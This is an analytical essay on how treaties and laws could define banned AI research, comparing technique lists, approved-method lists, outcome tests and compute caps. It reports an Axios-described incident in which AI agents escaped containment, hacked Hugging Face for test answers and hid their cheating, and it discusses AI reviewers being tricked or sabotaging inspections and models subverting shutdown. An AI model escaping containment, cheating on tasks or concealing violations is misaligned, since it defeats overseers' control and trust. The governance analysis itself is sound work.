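The easiest way to evade a list of banned techniques is to rename one. Some forms of attention that use less computation than the standard form are mathematically identical to a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A developer could avoid the first entry in the sample annex by publishing the same calculation as recurrent-network research. To prevent this, the treaty can define the method by its calculation, and inspectors can test whether two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs. This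 works well if inspectors have the code, but less well if they have only a paper or a grant application.

A list of techniques can't easily stop a developer from finding a different calculation that does the same job, such as using a state-space model in place of attention. When the Control Council faced this problem with explosives, its list of forbidden propellants named two ingredients and added "or analogous substances". A chemist can judge whether two substances are analogous from their structure and how they burn. Two training methods would most obviously be analogous if they saved about the same amount of compute. Inspectors would then have to measure the savings, which would turn the list into a ban on outcomes.

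Researchers can also split a banned method into permitted parts. Suppose one group studies how to compress the updates that phones send to a server, another studies training that tolerates late messages, and a third studies how to recover from crashed machines. None of this work falls under the fourth entry in the sample annex, but someone who read all three papers could combine them into a system for training a large model across hidden sites, perhaps with a few weeks of engineering. The treaty could ban the combination, but by then the difficult research would be public. Banning the parts would stop much ordinary work on phones and networks.

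Finally, a list leaves out methods that nobody had thought of when it was written. A few innovations account for most of the measured gains in efficiency, so a short list could have covered much of past progress, but only if the drafters had known in advance which ones to include. The usual remedy is to add an open-ended phrase such as "including but not limited to", but this gives up the main advantage of a list, which is that researchers can be sure anything not listed is legal.

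Control Council Law No. 25 required laboratories to give notice before starting applied research on any subject outside its two schedules, and to describe the work and its potential. The authorities would learn of unexpected subjects early, and scientists would not have to guess whether those subjects were dangerous. In machine learning, the same rule would require a notice for almost every applied project, and secret projects would not send one. The rule would be more useful if it covered a few large laboratories rather than the whole field.

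### A list of approved methods

The opposite approach is to list what developers may use and presume everything else is restricted. Scher and colleagues propose such a "Whitelist" for monitored training runs. Any method missing from the list fails the check, so drafters do not have to foresee a new method to restrict it.

The Iran deal used the same approach for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran could build or test only the types that the deal named. Researchers, including those at universities, could still model new types on computers, but for ten years they needed the Joint Commission's approval before testing a prototype. The MIRI draft similarly exempts small training runs from its list. Centrifuges are easier to regulate, however. The parties agreed to write a standard template for describing eight types, and an inspector can look at the machines and count them. Training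 programs are harder to identify because two of them can look completely different and do the same thing.

Checking the large runs would be worthwhile even if small laboratories escape detection because, as Scher argues, violators would want monitored chips to make full use of a secret discovery.

Neither paper sets out the comparison step by step, but it could work like this:

1. Before the run, the operator submits the code, the settings and a description of the data.
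2. A reviewer, probably an AI system with human inspectors behind it, separates the code into parts such as the architecture, the optimiser and the way the chips share the work.
3. For each part, the reviewer finds the closest approved method and runs both on the same inputs. If the results match, apart from small rounding errors, the part passes under whatever name the operator gave it.
4. During the run, inspectors repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of training from saved weights. If they get the same result, the operator is probably running the code it submitted.

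The hypothetical 15% optimiser would fail at the third step, because it changes the weights differently from every approved optimiser. The comparison also prevents most evasion by renaming or substitution, since a new name doesn't change the outputs and a substitute must itself be on the approved list.

The AI reviewer is a weak point. Scher notes that it would have to be good at the job, resist attempts to trick it, and not sabotage the inspection. Inspectors also need proof that every program subject to review is actually reviewed. A human could recheck a sample of the AI's decisions, but would then see code that companies want to keep secret.

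Some innovations would pass even a perfect review of the code. A new scaling recipe appears as two ordinary numbers in the settings. A better way of choosing training data leaves only the chosen documents, which look much like any others. A developer might also start the run from weights already partly trained with an unapproved method on a secret cluster. The list would therefore need permitted ranges for settings, rules on data, and a requirement to start from random or approved weights. The data rules are the least ready. Scher says that methods for verifying which data went into a model need more research.

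The list also does nothing about training in secret data centres, and its reach shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would fall below the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it using any method.

### What the approved list costs ordinary research

The list would make little difference to most university researchers. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²² FLOP is enough for a model of about 9 billion parameters, and people could train anything smaller with any method that the research ban itself allowed. The list would mainly burden those who need larger runs, some of whom are building systems other than chatbots.

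Suppose climate scientists plan a run of 3 × 10²² FLOP for a weather model, using a new layer that handles the curved surface of the Earth better than existing ones. The layer has no obvious use in a language model, but it isn't on the list, so they have to apply for approval. If the first design doesn't work after a three-month review, they have to apply again for the second. Researchers often try dozens of variations, and many problems appear only at full size. An exemption for application-specific research would not help unless it also covered the methods used in monitored runs.

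Scher's version of the test is less strict than a list alone, because it would also accept a new method that is irrelevant to frontier AI. The climate group might get approval quickly on that basis. But somebody would have to judge that the layer is irrelevant, and every new method that might be harmless would need the same kind of judgement, which the list was meant to avoid.

A strict list could also hold up safety research. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers know how to align a superintelligence with human interests, and some of that work may require new training methods, tested on fairly large models. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. The technical body would have to approve some methods that carry a risk or accept slower progress on the problem the treaty exists to solve.

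Reviewers would also face a lot of trivial cases. Programmers constantly fix bugs and update software libraries, and a small change in the order of calculations can alter a model's weights after thousands of steps. If reviewers allow only exact matches, they will flag harmless updates every week, but if they allow too much variation, a developer could hide a small improvement within it. Reviewers could avoid much of this problem by testing each part over a few steps, before the differences build up.

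### Where the first list would come from

Compiling the approved methods from scratch would take years, but developers have already published much of the material. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often publish a report on how they trained them. The Olmo 3 and Apertus teams also released their code and details of their data. A record like this gives the drafters a description, a working example and a date, so any government can check that the method existed before the treaty. Approving a published method also reveals nothing new.

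Released weights come with the exact architecture, since nobody could run the model without it, but they do not show which optimiser the developer used or how it filtered the data. If the accompanying report were vague, the drafters would therefore know only part of how the model was made. They would have to ask the developer about the other methods or leave them off the list.

A starting list drawn from public recipes would omit the leading companies' newest methods. Scher estimates that groups relying on open-source knowledge might be several months behind the frontier. Supporters of a halt would probably welcome this gap, since monitored runs would begin from slightly weaker methods. The companies would object. An inspector who found one of their old unpublished methods in a run might also mistake it for a new discovery. Developers could prevent that mistake by depositing a sealed, dated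 description of their unpublished methods before the treaty took effect. The deposit would prove that a method was old without adding it to the approved list.

The drafters would also have to choose between approving separate methods and approving whole recipes. If the list offers ten options for each of six parts of a recipe, it permits a million combinations. Nobody has tried most of them, and one might be much more efficient than any recipe in use. Approving whole recipes would avoid this risk, because a monitored run would have to follow a published procedure from start to finish, changing only its size. But it would also be much stricter for scientists outside language modelling. The drafters would need to add recipes for weather, proteins and other subjects, and could restrict each one to its own kind of data so that language-model developers could not use it.

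## Defining the ban by outcome

A treaty can also restrict research according to what it achieves, regardless of how the method works. Developers could not then evade the ban by renaming a technique or finding a substitute for it, and drafters would not have to foresee the next discovery. MIRI's November draft takes this approach where it restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI".

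The outcome can be a capability, meaning something an AI system built with the new method can do, or a saving in compute. Developers can often turn a saving into a capability, but inspectors would test for the two differently. They need a finished model to judge a capability and a comparison of two ways of training to judge a saving.

### Catastrophe and its precursors

Some campaigners want to ban any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez objects that such a rule takes effect too late, because if extinction defines the offence, nobody will be left to enforce the law once someone commits it.

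The word "could" lets a government act somewhat earlier than that. But prosecutors would have to prove a danger that had not yet appeared, and the company would call experts to dispute it.

Hernandez would instead ban precursor capabilities, the abilities that make a catastrophe possible and that evaluators can observe beforehand. As illustrations, not a proposal, Hernandez lists a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and systematically deceive people. A developer would be liable for any system with such an ability, even if the developer did not intend it and no harm had occurred. Other laws already work this way. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and supplying restricted software from the United States without a licence is an offence regardless of intent.

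These thresholds are modeled on figures from nuclear arms control, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The comparison is loose. The 8 kg figure is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and the IAEA uses it to plan inspections, not to limit what countries may own. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. More importantly, inspectors can weigh plutonium, but deception has no agreed unit of measurement, so whether a system met a threshold such as "deceives its users in 5% of trials" would depend entirely on the trials chosen.

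Hernandez insists on precision because companies exploit vague rules. Multinationals avoid tax by obeying the letter of the law while still achieving most of what it was meant to prevent. A ban on dangerous AI would fail if companies could get around it in the same way. If AI safety researchers do not define the precursors, Hernandez expects politicians to settle for whatever is easiest to measure, probably training compute.

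Several readers disagreed in the online discussion that followed. One said most proposals they had seen already used limits on compute or chips, and Hernandez conceded that the original claim was too broad. Another argued for starting with a definition that is too wide and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because the industry may become harder to regulate while everyone waits for a precise one. Hernandez agreed that governments cannot wait for a perfect definition.

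The most damaging reply concerned the former US ban on assault weapons, which named models and features, including magazines of more than ten rounds. The law was about as specific as Hernandez could want, but the reader argued that many of the features were cosmetic, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A list of precursor capabilities could fail in the same way if drafters chose them because they were easy to test.

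This reader preferred a list of forbidden projects plus a general rule forbidding any newly discovered route to superintelligence, with the United States and China ready to use military force to enforce it. Hernandez answered that company lawyers would still look for gaps in the written text. People who helped write a European code of practice for AI had told Hernandez that the companies due to sign it kept getting it weakened, even though it was voluntary.

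### The definitions in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill of September 2026 combines a definition by catastrophe with a list of precursors. In the summary they published before the full text, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one is banned:

- AI that exhibits, or that someone can easily modify to exhibit, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks
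- AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government

When the sponsors unveiled the bill three weeks later, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the first definition differently, as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. A company could already be selling AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, depending on which people and tasks the regulator picks. A system that exceeds human ability is further off, though a court would still have to decide whether to compare it with an average adult or with the best expert in each field.

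The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. An early press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a banned ability.

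This is close to what Hernandez recommends. Schlangen's criticism in Reason in November 2026 concerns what happens when existing systems already have the precursors. The sponsors said when they introduced the bill that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' account, then, the leading developers' current systems have two of the six traits, and the bill would outlaw them.

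Schlangen accepts that "greatly accelerate" leaves room for argument. That month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research. People could disagree about whether a doubling satisfies "greatly", but "automate" has no such qualifier.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) provides independent evidence for the hacking trait. It describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment.

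The sponsors may have intended the broad reach that Schlangen presents as a flaw in the bill. According to their summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they evidently expected some systems to have them. The wording has two other problems for a drafter. A precursor that current models already display gives no warning of anything worse. The phrase "could lead to" also requires someone to predict which traits lead to superintelligence, and a list of precursors was supposed to make that prediction unnecessary.

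### Judging research before there is a model

The bill applies to AI systems, which evaluators can at least test. A ban on research has to apply to an idea, perhaps years before anyone builds a powerful model with it. A new optimiser has no capabilities of its own. The capabilities it makes possible depend on the size of the model people train with it, the training data, and the post-training.

A regulator can therefore ask for a prediction or wait for a result. A project's cost is a poor basis for predicting its outcome. One of Hernandez's readers recalled that about four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early reasoning model, university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. The reader said reasoning models brought a sharp increase in mathematical and coding skill, but a reviewer who looked only at the budget would have seen no reason for concern.

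If the regulator waits for a result before judging a method, researchers will already know the method by then. They will still know how they trained the model even if a government orders the company to delete it.

A ban on dangerous capabilities requires showing that a model lacks them, but tests cannot show this even for a finished model. A success shows that the model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong prompt. The same model might succeed with more time to reason, better tools or a little extra training. Sanders and Casar try to cover this with their wording on easy modification, but a developer would then have to show that nobody could easily improve the model. Some models may also conceal what they are doing. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors'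 instructions.

Another weakness of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, is that each one can tell models apart only over a limited range of difficulty (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). For example, OpenAI's first GPT model and its much better successor, GPT-2, would both score zero on a set of very hard mathematics problems. On an old test of common sense, two recent reasoning models would both get nearly everything right. Most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months.

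Their remedy is to combine many benchmarks on one scale. They used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and the slope depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

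A drafter could use such a scale to replace the word "significantly" in MIRI's text. For example, the treaty might restrict any method that, with the same training compute, raises a model's capability by more than 0.1 units, or about two months of progress at the recent rate. Researchers would then know the limit. But the ten best models in the paper were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so a small measurement error could determine whether a method was restricted. The scale also treats capability as a single number, which is a simplification according to the paper. And someone would have to train a model with the new method before its effect could be measured.

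### Defining a compute-equivalent gain

A limit on compute savings avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to decide which abilities are dangerous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain by comparing an old training method, A, with a new one, A′. If A reaches a given performance with compute C and A′ matches it with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method reaches a certain error with 10²² FLOP and the new one reaches it with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the gain at 10²² FLOP is 5.

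The definition makes the gain a function of compute, so one method can have a different gain at every size of training run. The reason lies in how error falls as training grows. Part of a language model's error is irreducible, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The rest usually follows a power law. For the old method it might be a × C^(−α), and for the new one b × C^(−β), where larger exponents mean that error falls faster. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the compute that each method needs gives:

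f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the last term disappears and the gain is the same at every size. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute. With made-up exponents of 0.07 for the old method and 0.09 for the new one, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.8. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 9 at 10²² FLOP would cut it by a factor of 25 at 10²⁴.

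### Where past gains came from

In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated from hundreds of language models that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular discoveries.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model records word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed error. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, a type of recurrent network widely used before it. They then included rough published estimates for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only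 part of the network for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The combined gain was about 76, far short of 22,000.

They trained Transformers at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs up to 20.5 million. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. But when they reversed four of the main changes made to Transformers since 2017, the model became less efficient by about the same factor at every size.

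Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that depends on size, which came from a change in scaling recipe. The recipe that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 increases data more slowly than the 2022 recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, which increases data and parameters equally. Gundlach's team calculated that the two recipes perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, and that the newer one performs better in larger runs. An inspector who compared them in small experiments would have concluded that the newer recipe was hardly worth restricting.

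The paper then extrapolates these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size, the Transformer with the older scaling recipe gives a 352-fold gain over the LSTM. The newer recipe multiplies this by 3.7, and all the gains that do not depend on size multiply it by another 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because the factors multiply, the paper compares their logarithms, and by that measure the Transformer and the newer scaling recipe make up 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, which may come from data, other small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

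Those errors could be large, because the experiments used tiny models and a slight change in the LSTM's exponent changes the final figure a lot. Few researchers have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so better training settings might also narrow the gap. The general pattern is better supported, since an earlier study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found that Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do.

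The results give some support to Scher's argument that a cap on training would slow research, since the most valuable methods seem to help mainly in large runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient over the decade, less than the improvement in hardware. But MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 77 times the compute at which the paper finds a 3,360-fold gain, so such methods could still produce large gains under the cap.

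### A ten-times rule

Suppose a treaty contains this clause:

> No party may conduct or allow research that yields a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10.

It looks much more precise than MIRI's "dramatically". The table applies it to the Transformer, using figures from Gundlach and colleagues. The first two rows come from their experiments and the last two are extrapolations.

| Where the comparison is made | Gain over the LSTM | Under the clause |
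|---|---|---|
| Error 3.4 above the irreducible level | 7.9 | Lawful |
| Error 2.5 above the irreducible level | 29 | Banned |
| Compute of notable models in 2017 | About 77 | Banned |
| Compute of notable models in 2023, older scaling recipe | 352 | Banned |

Training a Transformer to the first error level takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, or two seconds on an H100. The Transformer's inventors could have run that experiment, reported a gain of 7.9 and continued lawfully. A rival who trained the same design for longer would have measured a gain of 29 and reported them for breaking the treaty. Both measurements would have been correct. Other researchers' estimates of the gain range from 7.2, which is lawful, to 60.

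The obvious solution is to set a fixed amount of compute for the comparison, for instance 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would train the reference method once with that much and record the result. They would then train each new method with a tenth as much. If a new method did at least as well as the reference, its gain would be 10 or more. A run of 10²¹ FLOP takes a little over a day on 16 H100s, so a well-equipped agency could test many methods this way.

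But the result would apply only at the chosen size. A method with a gain of 9 at that size would pass, although its gain might be much larger in a frontier run. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better, which would pass every test on small models. Inspectors could test at 10²⁴ FLOP, but each candidate would then need 10²³ FLOP, or about two days on 1,000 H100s. The agency would also be training models near the treaty's limit.

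The clause also has to name the reference method, because the measured rate of progress depends on it. In the paper's example, a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last, seems to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM. The same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so against that baseline they show no progress.

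If the treaty permanently measures efficiency against the best method of its first year, two successive discoveries that each improve efficiency fourfold could together exceed the tenfold limit. If the reference moves with each lawful discovery, efficiency can rise indefinitely in steps of less than tenfold. A permanent reference is better for a treaty meant to last, even though it is harsher on later researchers.

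Regulators could not find the running total by multiplying the gains reported in separate papers. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured one at a time, they got 21.7, but the same improvements used together gave only 7.9. Under a ten-times rule, regulators would stop the research if they used the first figure and allow it if they used the second. They would have to test each new method in combination with those already in use.

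An easier option is to define the gain by a fixed, modest target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training needed to match GPT-2's error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Almost any laboratory could repeat that measurement. But GPT-2 is weak by present standards, and the paper adds that a fuller measure would include what models can do after training and how the gain varies with scale.

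A clause based on training FLOP would also miss some important advances. Gundlach and colleagues mention a way of calculating attention that saves time and energy but performs the same number of operations. Training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without reducing the compute needed for pre-training. They also cite an estimate that the improvement from reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

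### The American rule on gain-of-function research

This kind of definition has a longer history in biology. Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes making it more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, to restrict federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order covers research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent.

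The words "seek or achieve" cover a scientist who tries to make a virus more contagious and fails, as well as one who does it by accident. The 2024 policy that the order set out to replace relied on what reviewers could reasonably anticipate before the work began. An AI treaty with the newer wording would require a laboratory to stop even if it found a tenfold saving by accident.

The word "seek" would be much harder to use in AI than in biology. Few biologists want to make a virus more dangerous, so that intention singles out a small number of projects. A ban on seeking better or cheaper models would, like Miotti's definition, cover most of machine learning. It could be limited to people seeking gains above a stated size, but researchers rarely know how large a gain to expect.

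The order also shows that a laboratory cannot tell from a list of outcomes which experiments to stop. Someone still has to decide which consequences are significant, much as someone would have to interpret "materially" in MIRI's draft. The White House science office had 120 days to produce a new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline.

One of Hernandez's readers argued against relying on definitions at all, giving the example of a company with poor safety precautions that is making a deadly virus more contagious while its lawyers insist that it is complying with the law. The reader would have the regulator ask biologists and military advisers what it would take to contain the laboratory, and then do that. This might work against one reckless company that everybody can identify, but it is less useful for thousands of machine-learning projects, most of them harmless, whose leaders need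 to know in advance whether they may go ahead.

### Ways around an outcome test

The easiest way for a developer to evade the ban is to choose a favourable test. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company that had found a powerful new way to train coding models could report its image scores instead of its coding scores. Under an efficiency rule, it could report the gain from a small training run. Inspectors can prevent both by choosing the tests themselves and not announcing all of them in advance.

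A developer could also skew the comparison through its choice of settings, which is harder to prevent. Every training method has settings, such as how quickly the weights change, and poor ones can make a good method look bad. Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which an older optimiser, SGD, nearly matched the popular Adam at training Transformers once it had the right settings. Researchers had long believed SGD was much worse. A developer who wanted to report a small gain could tune the old method carefully and the new one carelessly. To detect this, inspectors would need to retune both methods, which takes many training runs and people as skilled as the developer's staff.

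Researchers can also deny that they intended to produce the banned outcome. A team might say, perhaps truthfully, that its new optimiser is meant to improve speech recognition on phones. Hernandez proposes making intent irrelevant, as export law does. But strict liability also applies to people who discover a large saving by accident, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about it. A treaty could protect anyone who reports such a result promptly, though the authorities would then have to decide what to do with the discovery.

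The last way to evade the ban is to stop before anyone measures the banned result. A team tests its method at small sizes, sees the advantage growing and ends the experiment while the gain is still 7 or 8. It then publishes the code with a modest claim. Anyone with a larger cluster can finish the comparison, but the team hasn't broken a rule that depends on the results of its own research.

The treaty could require researchers to measure every new training method at the reference size before they publish it. A student whose experiments use 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would need 5,000 times as much compute for a run of 10²¹ FLOP. The inspection agency could run the test instead, but it would then tell the developer whether the method works at scale, which is the most expensive thing for a developer to find out.

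## Defining the ban by compute used

A limit on compute avoids the main problem with an outcome test, because a researcher can estimate how much compute an experiment needs before starting it. An inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as a reason for limiting training runs by FLOP. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until after training it, when it may be too late to contain it.

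A FLOP cap limits the total calculation in one run or over a set period, while a hardware cap limits how many operations per second someone's chips can perform. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the examples of a FLOP cap of 10²¹ FLOP per month and a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, or about five H100s. Over a year, this FLOP cap allows 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, but five H100s running constantly at full speed could perform about 13 times as much. A laboratory can therefore do a large calculation under a hardware cap if it is willing to wait, while a FLOP cap lets it own a large cluster that it rarely uses.

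### How the limits in the MIRI draft fit together

Scher and colleagues propose limits on both hardware and training compute. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and those above 10²⁴ FLOP would be prohibited, wherever they take place. For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, further training would be prohibited above 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so they try to prevent large modifications rather than use.

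The hardware limit helps enforce the FLOP limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could own without declaring it, would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. They assume the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. MIRI calls a two-year run "unprecedentedly long" and thinks somebody might notice it.

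The drafters chose 16 chips partly because very few individuals own that many, not because inspectors could reliably find such a cluster. They think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also a judgment. Nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take, and the usual way of forecasting from smaller runs assumes that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI describes the limit as a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods known before the agreement. To improve the odds, the drafters set it slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the limit costs about a million dollars.

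The two versions of the treaty differ on how training runs between the thresholds are approved. In the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the international agency has 30 days to respond to a proposed run, and the run is approved if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time. The November draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, and either can refuse.

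### Thresholds in existing law

Governments have so far used compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The developer of such a model must test for those risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and separately required reports on large computing clusters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as the first real example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

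| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100s | Declaration and monitoring of the chips | Proposed |
| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring of the run | Proposed |
| MIRI draft | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Ban | Proposed |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Proposed |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | In force |
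| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report to the government | Revoked |

MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the size that European law regulates but does not ban. Its proposal is the strictest of the eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only four of which give numbers. Of the other three that do, one bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two start at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's threshold.

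These thresholds apply to training runs and don't define banned research. Under MIRI's Article VIII, an experiment of any size can be illegal. A treaty could instead define banned research solely by a compute limit, so that any experiment below the limit would be lawful whatever its subject. Researchers would know which experiments were legal, and nobody would need permission to teach, write or do theoretical work. The limit would apply equally to a chatbot and a weather model, since a model's purpose can't be determined from a count of operations. But it would slow progress toward superintelligence only if the important discoveries needed more compute than it allowed.

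### How much compute past discoveries used

The best evidence on this point is Barnett's 2025 study, the source of Scher's figure that about half of innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Barnett examined Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and three earlier models that they built on. The study lists 36 pre-training innovations that the developers used, including architecture changes, optimisers, ways of preparing data and methods for dividing work among chips.

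For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. A few researchers supplied figures privately.

Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

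MIRI's thresholds would have stopped even less. In Barnett's list, 24 of the 36 innovations used less than 10²² FLOP, so none of the training runs behind them would have needed approval. The largest used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the threshold for the general ban. These totals cover all the experiments in a paper, so the individual runs were smaller.

Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to compute the same result, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to prove that they worked. They did need to test them on real hardware, and five of the nine used more capacity than 16 H100s. A FLOP cap would miss all nine, but a hardware cap would affect at least those five, which is a good reason to use both.

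However, the share of innovations that would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s is probably an overestimate. Barnett could not find the hardware used for 13 of the 36 innovations, and ten of those 13 used more than 10²² FLOP, so the sample leaves out most of the largest experiments. Some of the teams behind these experiments could still have met the cap by using fewer chips for longer.

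Experiments are also using more compute. Excluding innovations with negligible FLOP, Barnett found that compute per innovation rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity rose by a factor of 2.14. The compute that a dollar buys rises by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying better chips. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels may then slow research.

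Barnett's figures don't show the least compute that each discovery required, because researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use it sparingly. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

Other limitations could have the opposite effect, making the study's compute figures too low. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and the paper that introduces a method often doesn't include large-scale tests, which others run later. If a team tried ten ideas for each one that worked, and each used the same compute, an innovation listed at 10²¹ FLOP would have taken 10²² FLOP to find. The difference would matter under a monthly compute budget but not under a limit on each run, because each experiment would still use only 10²¹ FLOP. The study also excludes secret methods at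 companies such as OpenAI and Google, and all post-training research.

### The Transformer in 42 minutes

By Barnett's estimate, all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers had one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which at full speed would have needed about five and a half days. Sixteen H100s, at the speed that MIRI assumes, would take 42 minutes:

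4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 2,530 seconds

The owner of the largest undeclared cluster could repeat the whole set of experiments 250 times before reaching 10²² FLOP.

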